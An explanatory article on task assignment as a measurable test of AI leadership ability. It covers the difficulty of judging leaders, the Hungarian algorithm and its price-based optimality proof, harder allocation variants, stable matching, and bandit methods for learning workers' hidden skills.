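# Task assignment as a test of AI leadership ability

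## Why would task assignment help to test whether an AI can lead?

Task assignment means choosing which worker does which task. In its simplest form, there are as many tasks as workers, each worker takes one task, and the goal is to maximize total output. Anyone with a skill matrix, a table of the output each worker would produce on each task, can calculate the best assignment and prove that no other beats it. That assignment, or its total output, is called the optimum.

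People who test artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this problem. Companies increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to run teams. One model splits up a job, hands the pieces to other models and puts the results together. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice and says that whether a single model can run such a team is "largely unmeasured". This ability is hard to measure for much the same reasons as human leadership.

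### Leadership has no answer key

Unlike an arithmetic test, a test of leadership has no answer key, because a team's results depend on the followers and the circumstances as well as the leader, and judgments of the leader depend on who makes them.

*The Illusion of Leadership* (2001) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of circumstances. Participants played a coordination game that small groups almost always solve efficiently and large groups rarely do. After two or three rounds, the experimenters picked one player at random to give a speech urging the others to make the efficient choice. The small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, and participants attributed the difference to the leaders, although group size was the real cause. In a second experiment, participants in large groups voted to replace their leaders more often than those in small groups, at a small cost to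 themselves.

Outside the laboratory, luck has a similar effect, because a leader who happens to serve in good years looks good. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, measured how much of the variation in an outcome goes with the identity of the leader. They then shuffled the order in which the leaders of each country, firm or team had served, keeping every term of office whole, and measured again. If the real order explains no more of the variation than the shuffled ones, there is no sign that leaders made a difference. By this standard, sports coaches clearly matter, and so do national leaders, more in autocracies than in democracies. The evidence that chief executives affect their firms was slight. Even where leaders matter as a group, Berry and Fowler could not estimate any one leader's effect with statistical confidence, which is what an evaluation of a particular AI system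 has to do. Unlike a chief executive, an AI can be run through the same situation a hundred times to average out the luck, but testers still need a standard to compare the average with.

One way to judge a leader is to ask people who watched the leader at work. Supervisors' ratings of their employees give some idea of how reliable the answers would be. When two supervisors rate the same person, the reliability of their ratings is usually estimated at about .52, where 1 means no error. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed two samples of several hundred employees and traced more than 49% of the variance in ratings to the raters and more than 27% to general performance. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since one supervisor may see an employee meet clients while another sees the same employee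 manage logistics. These ratings also measure general job performance, so they bear on leadership only indirectly. Still, ratings that depend this much on the rater are a weak basis for judging what an AI can do.

With enough effort, researchers can estimate real differences in leadership skill. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) assigned each human leader at random to six different teams, predicted from everyone's individual skills how well each team should do, and looked for leaders whose teams kept beating the prediction. The teams solved puzzles in which each member holds clues that the others lack. Averaged over human teams and parallel teams of AI followers, leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems correctly, and leaders one standard deviation below average solved 10%. The paper calls its result a ground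 truth, but the result is a statistical estimate from one family of puzzles. The paper also describes the method as "costly and logistically challenging".

Tests built for AI systems have the same problem in other forms. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), Dai, Peng and colleagues had models play a chief executive who moves capital between business units on conflicting advice from four other executives. Most of the scenarios accept several strategic profiles, each with its own range of allocations. Fixed rules compute the score, so it is perfectly repeatable, but the researchers drew up the profiles, and someone with another view of corporate strategy could draw up different ones.

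Xiong and colleagues rely less on a judge, because a program checks the finished work. Every model they test manages the same pool of subordinate models, so only the manager varies. The best of their twelve models scored 60%, but it is hard to say what a perfect manager could have scored with those subordinates. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) similarly note that profit has no defined upper limit in an earlier test where a model runs a vending-machine business, so nobody can tell when a model has done as well as possible. They prefer stylised environments that are simple enough for the experimenters to work out the best action and grade worse ones against it.

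### A part of leading that can have one

Assignment fits that description, and managers really do it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, turned it into a test for people called the Assignment Game. Participants play a manager, see several days of output from each of three or four fictional workers, and then give every worker one task. Their score is the average output of each worker on the assigned task. Three workers allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments and four allow 24, and the best and worst of these set the highest and lowest possible scores in advance. The test therefore has a ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on any judge's opinion. However, Caplin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not capture social skills, leadership and other aspects of being a good manager.

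Task assignment tests part of organising work, which can be divided into three steps: learning who can do what, choosing who does what, and getting it done. *StaffPro* (2025) describes an LLM-based staffing system that roughly follows this division. The system keeps estimates of workers' skills, uses an LLM to score how well each worker suits a task, and draws up a schedule. Workers then accept or reject their tasks and can suggest improvements. In a task-assignment test, the skill matrix gives the tester a standard for judging the choice of who does what. If the tester withholds the matrix and the assigner has to discover it, the test also covers learning, but it becomes harder to say what counts as a good result. The test mostly leaves out getting the work done, because a tester who relies on the matrix assumes that people will deliver.

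### Three workers and three tasks

Suppose workers A, B and C would produce the following amounts on tasks 1, 2 and 3, where a unit of output is worth the same on every task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Writing A1 for "A does task 1", the six possible assignments come to these totals:

| Assignment | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
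| A1-B2-C3 | 9 + 6 + 1 | 16 |
| A1-B3-C2 | 9 + 4 + 5 | 18 |
| A2-B1-C3 | 8 + 8 + 1 | 17 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 8 + 4 + 6 | 18 |
| A3-B1-C2 | 6 + 8 + 5 | 19 |
| A3-B2-C1 | 6 + 6 + 6 | 18 |

With so few possibilities a complete list is enough; larger teams call for an algorithm.

A outproduces both colleagues on every task and produces least on task 3, yet the only assignment that reaches 19 puts A on task 3. This is due to comparative advantage, the principle that a worker should do the task where using them reduces output elsewhere the least, which need not be the task they do best. Without A, the most B and C can produce on any two of the three tasks is 13, with B on task 1 and C on task 2. If A takes task 1, A produces 9, but B and C are left with tasks 2 and 3 and their best total drops to 9. That is 4 less than before, so the net gain is 5. If A takes task 2, A produces 8 and the others produce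 3 less, so the net gain is again 5. If A takes task 3, A produces only 6, but B and C still produce 13, so the net gain is 6.

A natural shortcut gives the worst of the six possible totals here. The shortcut is to pick the largest number in the matrix, cross out its row and column, and repeat. It assigns A to task 1 for an output of 9, then B to task 2 for 6, which leaves C with task 3 for 1. The total is 16. Random assignment would do better on average, since the six totals add up to 106, for a mean of 17.67.

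Caplin and colleagues found that people do something very similar. Participants in the Assignment Game frequently chose the best task for worker 1, then the best remaining task for worker 2, and so on, even though they eventually saw everyone's figures and could change their choices at any time. On the matrix above, this "sequential assignment heuristic" also gives 16 if the workers come up in the order A, B, C. In the order B, C, A it gives 19. All three workers do best on task 1 and worst on task 3, so whoever comes first takes task 1, whoever comes last gets task 3, and each of the six possible orders leads to a different assignment. An assigner who met these workers in random order and used the heuristic would therefore do no better, on average, than one who drew the assignments from a hat.

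### Putting a number on a choice

A raw total is awkward to read. The shortcut's 16 is 84% of the optimum, which sounds respectable until one notices that random assignment averages 93%. The normalised score takes chance as its zero point:

normalised score = (result − random average) / (optimum − random average)

An optimal assignment scores 1, and an assigner no better than chance scores 0 on average. The shortcut scores (16 − 17.67) / (19 − 17.67), or −1.25. A total of 17 scores −0.5, and a total of 18 scores 0.25. The scale has no fixed minimum because the lowest possible score depends on the matrix. If every assignment gives the same total, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A scale running from the worst assignment to the best would give random guessing 0.56 in this example, which would look like partial competence.

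Quite different failures can produce the same score. Consider three assigners who all end up with 17. The first wrongly believes that C would produce 5 on task 3, when the true figure is 1, so A2-B1-C3 looks best, with an expected total of 21, but it delivers 17. The second knows the matrix perfectly but goes through the workers in the order B, A, C, giving each the best task left, and arrives at the same assignment. The third picks the true optimum, A3-B1-C2, but worker A is annoyed at getting the worst task and produces 4 units instead of the 6 in the matrix. All three score −0.5. The first assigner failed to learn what the workers could produce, the second failed to choose the best assignment, and the third made the best choice according to the matrix but failed to get the work done. A test that records only the final total cannot distinguish these failures, so it also has to record what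 the assigner believed and what it chose.

Calling 19 the right answer also assumes that someone has said what the assigner should aim for. Fish and colleagues give the case of a manager who has to weigh efficiency against equality when handing out tasks, and note that several answers could then count as correct. The same choice arises in the three-worker example, where A3-B2-C1 has every worker producing 6, for a total of 18, while the assignment that totals 19 has A producing 6, B 8 and C 5. A manager who cares about an even spread might give up one unit of output to get it, but a marker who looks only at the total would score that manager at 0.25. The instructions therefore have to state the objective before the test begins, or the score will reflect the assigner's preferences as well as its ability.

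### Why AI safety evaluators care

Researchers who assess the dangers of AI can use such measurements in inability arguments, which claim that an AI system is safe in some respect because it lacks a capability that the harm would require. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual structure. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, works out how a system or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are meant to be such that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after being trained to succeed at them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this kind as a set of capability red lines, with evidence that the system does not cross them. Developers were relying primarily on inability arguments when *Towards evaluations-based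 safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) appeared, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still gives as an example the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Some harmful plans require many people or AI agents, and a developer might argue that the model could not organise them well enough to carry out those plans. The developer would need measurements to support this claim, and an assignment problem with a known optimum is one candidate for the proxy task. How much a score on it proves about organising people depends on how much of the plan consists of assigning tasks.

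## When can the best assignment be computed?

Listing every assignment worked for the three-worker example, but the list soon becomes too long for larger teams. The psychologist Robert Thorndike, who studied how to place personnel in jobs, ran into this difficulty around 1950. The blog Yet Another Math Programming Consultant (2018) quotes his complaint about a mathematician who saw no problem, since anyone could try a finite number of possibilities and pick the best. Thorndike pointed out that ten men and ten jobs already allow more than three and a half million assignments. For n workers and n tasks, there are n! assignments, or n × (n − 1) × ... × 1. With 20 workers, a computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need about 77 years. Schrijver's *On the history of combinatorial optimization (till 1960)* credits the assignment problem with helping mathematicians see that a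 method can be certain to finish and still be useless in practice.

Fortunately, there is a much faster method, and it produces a proof that its answer is right.

### The problem in symbols

Write aᵢⱼ for the output of worker i on task j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if worker i gets task j and 0 if not. The linear assignment problem is to choose the xᵢⱼ so as to

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every worker i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every task j.

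The first constraint gives every worker exactly one task, and the second gives every task exactly one worker. The problem is linear because the total is a sum in which A's output on task 3 counts as 6 whatever B and C are doing. If the table holds costs instead of outputs, the goal is the smallest sum, and the same methods work with the signs reversed. If there are more workers than tasks, adding dummy tasks with zero output for every worker makes the numbers equal.

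Heckman (2023), in *Notes on "Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities"*, observes that the formulation requires only the output of each match, not a measure of skill. A tester does not have to say whether A's 9 on task 1 reflects talent, experience or better tools.

### The Hungarian algorithm

In *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (1955), Kuhn built the standard method from results that the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry had published in 1931. It later turned out that Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, had already found essentially the same procedure. Kuhn recalled in *A tale of three eras* (2012) that he solved several problems with 12 workers and 12 jobs by hand, each in under two hours. A problem of that size has about 479 million possible assignments.

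The method gives every worker a value and every task a price. In every cell of the matrix, the worker's value plus the task's price must be at least the output. An easy way to start is to set each worker's value to that worker's highest output and every price to zero. The next step is to find the exact cells, where value plus price equals the output, and try to give every worker a task using only those cells. If this succeeds, the assignment is optimal.

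If it fails, some group of workers has exact cells in fewer tasks than the group has workers. The method raises the price of each of those tasks by 1 and lowers the value of each worker in the group by 1. Value plus price is still at least the output in every cell, and the sum of all values and prices falls because the group has more workers than tasks. The method then tries again.

For the running example, the steps are as follows:

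| Values of A, B, C | Prices of tasks 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Exact cells | Workers placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 23 | A1, B1, C1 | 1 |
| 8, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 21 | A1, A2, B1, C1, C2 | 2 |
| 7, 6, 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 20 | A1, A2, B1, C1, C2 | 2 |
| 6, 5, 3 | 3, 2, 0 | 19 | A1, A2, A3, B1, C1, C2 | 3 |

At first, all three workers compete for task 1 because it is the best task for each of them. Once its price reaches 1, A and C find task 2 just as good, but three workers are still competing for two tasks. The prices of both tasks then rise twice more, until A finds task 3, whose price is still 0, just as good. Every worker can now have a task, with A taking task 3, B taking task 1 and C taking task 2.

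Even after the right cells are identified, a bad first placement can prevent a complete assignment. If the last step begins by putting A on task 1 and C on task 2, B has no exact cell left. Kuhn's method therefore also searches for transfers, which are chains of moves that free a task for a worker who has none. Here, moving A from task 1 to task 3 frees task 1 for B.

James Munkres showed in 1957 that the number of steps the algorithm needs grows only as a fixed power of the number of workers, n. For a full matrix, Bertsekas (1981) notes, it is roughly proportional to n³. For 20 workers, n³ is 8,000, while the number of possible assignments, 20!, is about 2.4 billion billion. In *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004), the algorithm matched 300 robots to 300 tasks in less than a second on a 700 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary processor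 of that period.

### A proof that fits in a table

The final values and prices also prove that the answer is right, and a reader can check the proof without knowing the algorithm. Each cell below shows the sum of value and price, followed by the actual output.

| | Task 1 (price 3) | Task 2 (price 2) | Task 3 (price 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 6) | 9, output 9 | 8, output 8 | 6, output 6 |
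| B (value 5) | 8, output 8 | 7, output 6 | 5, output 4 |
| C (value 3) | 6, output 6 | 5, output 5 | 3, output 1 |

Every assignment uses each worker and each task once, so the values and prices for its three cells always add up to 6 + 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 19. No cell's output exceeds its value plus price, so no assignment can produce more than 19. A3-B1-C2 produces exactly 19, so it is optimal. It is also the only optimal assignment. The output in B2, B3 and C3 is less than value plus price, so any assignment that uses one of those cells produces less than 19. Without them, only A can do task 3, which leaves task 1 for B and task 2 for C.

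Such a proof exists for every linear assignment problem. Kuhn showed that the smallest possible sum of values and prices always equals the largest possible output, which is an example of duality.

The prices can also be read as market prices. Suppose workers buy tasks at these prices and keep what they produce. A makes a profit of 6 on any of the three tasks. B makes 5 on task 1 and 4 on either of the others, and C makes 3 on task 1 or task 2 and 1 on task 3. Each worker can take a task that gives them their highest profit without any two taking the same one, so a market at these prices could reach the assignment a planner would choose. Gerkey and Matarić use this to explain why some robot teams allocate tasks well by auction.

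The main benefit for an evaluator is being able to check answers with little effort and without relying on anyone's judgment. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs random cost tables to solve and took the Hungarian algorithm's answer as the ground truth. They counted a response as correct only if it matched that answer exactly, and they used another LLM to compare the two. It would be safer to compare the total costs of the two assignments, because different assignments can tie for best and an exact match would mark one of them wrong. Comparing totals also wouldn't require an LLM judge.

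### Where the computation gets hard

The calculation requires that each worker has one task, each task needs one worker, and the total output is the sum of the individual outputs. Gerkey and Matarić classify allocation problems by whether a worker can do several tasks at once, whether some tasks need several workers, and whether the assigner allocates only for the present or also plans a schedule. They wrote about robots, but the classification applies equally to people or software. Of the eight combinations, only the one that amounts to linear assignment is easy. The other seven are NP-hard, which means that every known method guaranteed to find the best answer can take impractically long on large problems. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists.

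Scheduling is hard even when every worker does one task at a time and the tasks are independent. Limited capacity also makes assignment hard. Suppose that C is away, A has 8 hours and B has 10, and tasks 1, 2 and 3 take 5, 4 and 5 hours whoever does them. A has time for only one task, so B does the other two. The three ways of dividing the work produce 19, 20 and 20. This is a small example of the generalised assignment problem, in which each task uses part of a worker's capacity.

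Prices can no longer prove that an assignment is best here. Even with prices on hours as well as tasks, the lowest bound is 21.6, with A's hours at 0.4 each, B's at 0, and the tasks at 8, 6.4 and 4. This bound is too high because it must also hold when tasks are split. If A did task 2 and four-fifths of task 3, and B did the rest, they would produce 21.6. With one task each, splitting never helps, a result Schrijver traces to a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff published in 1946. That is why the price proof in the running example gives a bound equal to the best total.

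When a task needs a team, the value of a group is generally not the sum of what its members would produce alone. Gerkey and Matarić give the example of a task that requires a particular device. A group without the device is worth nothing for that task, however able its members are. The tester therefore needs a value for every possible group instead of every worker, and ten workers can form 1,023 groups.

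Workers can also help or hinder each other while doing separate tasks. *Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities* (Koopmans and Beckmann, 1955; journal version 1957) considers how to assign factories to sites. When factories ship goods to each other, the best site for one depends on where the others are. In the running example, if the team produces 3 extra units whenever A and B hold tasks 1 and 2, in either order, then A2-B1-C3 rises from 17 to 20 and beats the old optimum of 19. The bonus depends on two assignments together, so it can't be put in a single cell of the matrix. It is written as a product of two choices, as in 3 × x(A,2) × x(B,1), which is why this is called the quadratic assignment problem. The problem is NP-hard and takes far more information to specify. With ten workers and ten tasks, the linear case needs 100 outputs, and the quadratic case adds up to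 4,050 bonuses and penalties if every pair of workers can interact.

The best assignment can also depend on the order of the tasks. The distance a robot travels to reach a room depends on which room it visited before, and some tasks cannot start until others have finished. Gerkey and Matarić leave such cases outside their classification. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends it to problems with interrelated utilities and constraints. Sims (2022) lists four levels of dependency: none, dependency within one worker's schedule, dependency between the schedules of different workers, and complex dependency, in which even the list of subtasks depends on how the assigner breaks up the job.

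In all these cases the tester has the figures and lacks only the computing time, but with teams of AI models the figures themselves may be missing. In *MALBO*, Sabbatella (2025) considers how to choose a model for each role in such a team. One model can fill several roles, so M models and N roles give Mᴺ possible teams, or 10,000 for ten models and four roles. The only way to learn how well a team performs is to run it on real tasks, which takes time and money. Sabbatella uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical technique that uses the results from teams already tried to predict which one is worth trying next. The search found mixed teams that cost up to 65.8% less than teams built on a single model, with the same top performance. These are the best teams it found, but there is no proof that they are the best possible.

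### What a scorer can do without an exact answer

Computational hardness may not matter in small tests. Eight tasks can be assigned to eight workers, one each, in 40,320 ways, and a computer can check them all almost instantly, even if every pair of workers interacts. A tester who wants both a realistic problem and an exact answer can keep the team small.

For larger problems, the tester can find lower and upper limits on the optimum. Any known assignment gives a lower limit, and a price argument or something similar gives an upper one. In the example with limited hours, 20 is achievable and nothing above 21.6 is possible. Outputs there are whole numbers, so the optimum is 20 or 21, and an assigner who reaches 20 has at least 95% of it. *The Quadratic Assignment Problem* applies the same idea to problems where workers or factories interact. It calculates a lower limit on the cost and uses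 that limit in an algorithm for finding the optimum.

If the optimum is known only to lie between two limits, the normalised score is also known only within a range. In the case where A and B together produce a bonus of 3, the old price proof shows that the outputs in the matrix cannot add up to more than 19, so the total cannot exceed 22. The random average rises to 18.67, and for large problems a tester can estimate it by drawing assignments at random. If the best total that anyone has found is 20, the optimum lies somewhere from 20 to 22. An assigner who delivers 19 then has a normalised score between 0.10 and 0.25. That range is imprecise, but it shows that the assigner did little better than chance.

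An approximation algorithm can supply the lower limit, but it is a poor substitute for the optimum. The greedy algorithm, which always takes the largest number left, reaches at least half of the optimum in any linear assignment problem, but sometimes little more. Suppose one worker would produce 11 and 10 on two tasks and the other 10 and 0. The greedy algorithm takes the 11 and ends up with a total of 11, while the optimum is 20 and random assignment averages 15.5. An algorithm guaranteed to reach half the optimum can therefore do worse than chance. If a tester used the greedy total in place of the optimum, good assigners would score above 1 or, where the greedy algorithm does worse than chance, better assignments would get lower scores. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that the greedy algorithm does extremely well on typical robot problems, but a test made of such problems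 would hardly distinguish an assigner who optimises from one who always takes the largest number left.

If tasks arrive one at a time and each assignment is final, the assigner has to commit without knowing what comes next, so sometimes no assigner could have reached the optimum. Suppose each task in the running example goes to the best worker still free. The total is 16 if the tasks arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, and 18 if they arrive in the order 3, 2, 1. According to Gerkey and Matarić, this rule guarantees at least a third of what an assigner with hindsight would achieve, and no other rule can guarantee more without some model of future tasks. A low score relative to the hindsight optimum may therefore be due to the order of arrival rather than a weakness in the assigner.

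### Best for what purpose?

In the running example, a manager who wants an even spread already chooses differently from one who wants the highest total. A third objective, stable matching, picks yet another assignment:

| Objective | Assignment | Outputs of A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total output | A3-B1-C2 | 6, 8, 5 | 19 |
| Even shares | A3-B2-C1 | 6, 6, 6 | 18 |
| Stable matching | A1-B2-C3 | 9, 6, 1 | 16 |

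One way to define "even shares" is to make the lowest individual output as high as possible. This is easy to compute when everybody has one task. The manager can pick a threshold, cross out every cell below it, and check whether the remaining cells still allow a complete assignment. They do at a threshold of 6 but not at 7, because C has no cell that high. When each worker has several tasks, a manager may instead want to even out the hours, so that the busiest worker finishes as early as possible. Gerkey and Matarić report that this version is NP-hard, so the choice of objective can change the difficulty of the problem as well as its answer.

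Stable matching comes from David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). It applies when both sides have preferences and can act on them. Suppose each task belongs to a client, clients prefer workers who would produce more for them, and workers prefer tasks on which they would produce more. A worker and a client form a blocking pair if they both prefer each other to their current matches. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pairs.

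The assignment with the highest output is not stable. A has task 3 but would prefer task 1, and the client for task 1 has B, who produces 8, but would prefer A, who would produce 9. A and this client are a blocking pair, because both would prefer to be matched with each other. A and the client for task 2 are another.

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists when there are two sides of this kind, and showed how to find one. Each worker applies to their favourite client. Each client provisionally keeps the best applicant and turns away the rest, who apply to their next choice, and this repeats until nobody is left over. In this example, all three workers apply for task 1, and its client keeps A. B and C then apply for task 2, whose client keeps B, so C ends up with task 3. The result, A1-B2-C3, is the only stable matching here, meaning the only assignment that no worker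 and client would want to break. An assigner who chose it would still score well below chance on total output.

The conflict disappears if workers and clients can pay each other. Suppose they share the output according to the values and prices in the proof above, so that A receives 6, B 5 and C 3, and the three clients receive 3, 2 and 0. No worker and client could then gain by breaking away together, because no output in the matrix exceeds the worker's value plus the task's price. For example, A and the client for task 1 would produce 9 together, but they already receive 6 + 3 = 9. The assignment that produces 19 is therefore also stable when payments are allowed. Without payments, a manager who expects people to leave a bad match could have a good reason to prefer the assignment that produces 16, so the tester has to say whether the workers and clients in the test are free to leave.

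## What is the best possible result when the skills are hidden?

A new manager rarely has a skill matrix and has to find out what people can do while the work goes on. Even an able manager cannot avoid some early mistakes this way. The Hungarian algorithm's optimum is still well defined, but anyone who starts without the matrix may be unable to reach it.

### Two yardsticks

Suppose an assigner chooses between two assignments in each of five rounds. One produces 10 units a round and the other 6, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The assigner does not know which is better until it sees the first result.

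When the skills are hidden, the best achievable result is an expected total of 48. The assigner has to guess in the first round, with even odds of being right, and produces 8 on average. A perfect learner gets the other four rounds right and produces 10 in each, for an expected total of 8 + 40 = 48. An assigner who knew the skills from the start would produce 5 × 10 = 50, the full-information optimum. An assigner who never learns averages 8 per round, or 40 in total.

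Regret is the output lost over a run compared with the full-information optimum. The perfect learner has an expected regret of 2, and the assigner who never learns has 10. In a run of 100 rounds, the perfect learner's regret would still be 2, while the other assigner's would be 200. The best achievable result is therefore a smaller share of the full-information optimum in short tests. It is 80% with one round, 96% with five, and 99.8% with 100.

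The best achievable result is an average, so a single run can beat it. An assigner who picks one assignment at random and never changes it produces 50 half the time and 30 the other half. A perfect learner produces 50 if its first guess is right and 46 if it is wrong, so the two are indistinguishable in a run where the first guess is right.

The best achievable result also depends on what the assigner knows at the start. If the assigner knows that one of the assignments has a 90% chance of being the better one, the first round is worth 9.6 and the best achievable result rises to 49.6, while the full-information optimum is still 50.

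### Paying to find out

In this small case, the assigner gives up nothing to learn the answer, because either choice reveals it. Usually, the assigner would learn more from a different assignment than from the one that looks best. Choosing the one that looks best is called exploitation, and choosing another in order to learn is called exploration.

The three-worker example shows the conflict when the assigner knows the three rows of the skill matrix but not which row belongs to which worker. After each round it learns only the team's total. The first round is a blind guess, with an average total of 17.67. If the total is 16, 17 or 19, the assigner can work out which row belongs to each worker, because only one assignment produces each of these totals. A total of 18 leaves three possible matches between rows and workers.

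After an 18, the assigner could have the workers on tasks 1 and 2 change places. This produces 18, 18 or 19, depending on which explanation is true. No choice has a higher average than this one's 18.33, but a second 18 would leave two explanations open. The assigner could instead move everyone on by one task, with the worker on task 3 going to task 1. This produces 17, 18 or 19. The average is only 18, but each result has just one explanation.

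In the last round, the swap is better because there are no later rounds in which to use the information. If more rounds remain, moving everyone is better, since it loses a third of a unit now but gains two-thirds of a unit, on average, in the next round. Over five rounds, an assigner who plays perfectly can expect 93.17, compared with the full-information optimum of 95 and an average of 88.33 for an assigner who never learns.

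### Learning from each worker's output

Mathematicians study this conflict as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, called "arms", with unknown average payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many plays.

*Combinatorial Network Optimization with Unknown Variables* (Gai, Krishnamachari and Jain, 2010) describes a method that keeps a record for each pair of worker and task. Treating every possible assignment as a separate machine would require more than three and a half million machines for just ten workers. It would also waste information, because if A does task 1 in two different assignments, both results are evidence about the same cell of the matrix. The paper's "workers" are radio users and its "tasks" are channels, but the problem is the same.

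Their method is an upper-confidence rule, which gives every pair the benefit of the doubt:

1. Try every pair at least once. With n workers and n tasks, n well-chosen assignments are enough.
2. For each pair, calculate the average output so far and add a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks as the pair collects more results and grows slowly as the rounds go by.
3. Treat these optimistic figures as if they were the skill matrix, and find the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm.
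4. Use that assignment, record what each worker produces, and return to step 2.

*Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues, 2014) analyses a version in which the bonus is √(1.5 ln t / s), where t is the round, s is the number of times the pair has been tried, and outputs run from 0 to 1. If outputs run from 0 to 10, the bonus after 1,000 rounds is 1.6 for a pair with 400 results and 6.4 for a pair with 25. A pair that has averaged 1 in 25 tries then counts as 7.4, almost as much as the 7.6 for a pair that has averaged 6 in 400 tries. Trying the less-tested pair again either raises the team's output, if the optimism is justified, or produces disappointing results that lower the pair's figure.

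Gai and colleagues compared their rule with one that treats each assignment as a separate machine. With 4 users and 7 channels, there are 840 possible assignments but only 28 user-channel pairs. After two million simulated rounds, the separate-machine rule had about 15 times as much regret as theirs. With 5 users and 9 channels, it had about 72 times as much.

Regret under the upper-confidence rule keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Kveton and colleagues prove an upper limit that is proportional to

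(team size × number of pairs ÷ gap) × ln(rounds)

where the gap is the difference in output between the best assignment and the next best. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm, so the average loss per round approaches zero. A small gap raises the limit because the assigner needs more results to tell two similar assignments apart, even though each mistake costs less.

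They also show that, on some problems, no rule that learns reliably on every problem can improve on this limit by more than a constant factor. But their proof uses a specially constructed path-finding problem, so assignment may be easier. With the gaps held fixed, the limit for n workers and n tasks grows as n³, compared with n⁵ for the limit Gai and colleagues had proved.

These guarantees are of little use for scoring a short test. Suppose outputs in the running example vary between 0 and 10 around the figures in the matrix. The worst assignment loses 3 units a round, so nobody can lose more than 3,000 units on average in 1,000 rounds. The limit from Kveton and colleagues' theorem is about 6 million, and it falls below the worst possible loss only after about 4.5 million rounds. The rule may do far better than its guarantee, but a tester would have to run it to find out.

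Learning the skills and choosing the assignment are also separate tasks here. In *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014) use the same kind of rule with any solver that can turn estimated skills into an assignment. If the problem is hard and the solver can guarantee only, say, half of the optimum, they measure regret against that half. This regret can be low even if the results are far from optimal, so a tester who reports it has to state what it was measured against.

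### Learning from the team's total

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. The assigner may see what every pair would have produced, only what the pairs it chose produced, or only the final result. Managers often see only the final result, since a team may deliver one product or one sales figure.

Totals can never reveal individual skills if every worker always has exactly one task. Suppose A produced 4 units fewer on every task than the matrix shows, and C produced 4 units more. A's row would be 5, 4, 2, and C's would be 10, 9, 5. All six totals would stay the same, because every assignment includes both workers, even though A would go from being better than C at every task to being worse at every task.

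The assigner doesn't need to, because the best assignment is the same in both matrices. A change that affects all of a worker's outputs equally doesn't change which task that worker should have. The assigner can still infer comparative advantage from totals. In the running example, A1-B2-C3 produces 16 and A2-B1-C3 produces 17, so the assigner can learn that A and B together produce 1 more when they swap tasks 1 and 2, without knowing what either of them produced.

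If the totals contain no random variation, the assigner can try (n − 1)² + 1 well-chosen assignments and calculate the totals of all the others. The matrix has n² unknown outputs. Adding a constant to each row and column leaves every total unchanged if the constants sum to zero, and there are 2n − 2 independent ways to do this. That leaves n² − (2n − 2) = (n − 1)² + 1 quantities to learn.

For three workers, this is 5 out of 6 totals. The six assignments fall into two sets of three, each of which uses every cell of the matrix exactly once:

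| First set | Total | Second set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 | 16 | A1-B3-C2 | 18 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 18 | A2-B1-C3 | 17 |
| A3-B1-C2 | 19 | A3-B2-C1 | 18 |
| Sum | 53 | Sum | 53 |

Both sums must equal the sum of all nine outputs, which is 53. An assigner who has tried every assignment except A3-B1-C2 can therefore work out that this last one would produce 53 − 16 − 18 = 19, and identify it as the best without trying it.

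For ten workers, an assigner who sees only team totals can work out the totals for all 3,628,800 possible assignments from 82 of them. An assigner who sees each worker's output can fill in the whole matrix in ten rounds. If output varies randomly, both assigners need more rounds. Kveton and colleagues note that the known lower limit on worst-case regret is higher by a factor of the square root of the team size when only totals are visible, or a factor of 3 for nine workers.

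Seeing each worker's output instead of only the total sometimes makes little difference to the best achievable result. In the earlier case where the assigner has the rows but not the names, it would reveal who is who after one round, and the best achievable result over five rounds would rise from 93.17 to 93.67. Hiding individual outputs still affects what a tester can ask, because an assigner who sees only totals, and has no other information about the workers, cannot reasonably be marked down for failing to say what A produces on task 1.

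### Workers who come and go

The problem is harder in online labour markets, because workers arrive one at a time and the assigner must give each one a task immediately. Ho and Vaughan (2012) consider a requester who needs each task done a certain number of times in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*. Workers may return, but their skills are unknown at first.

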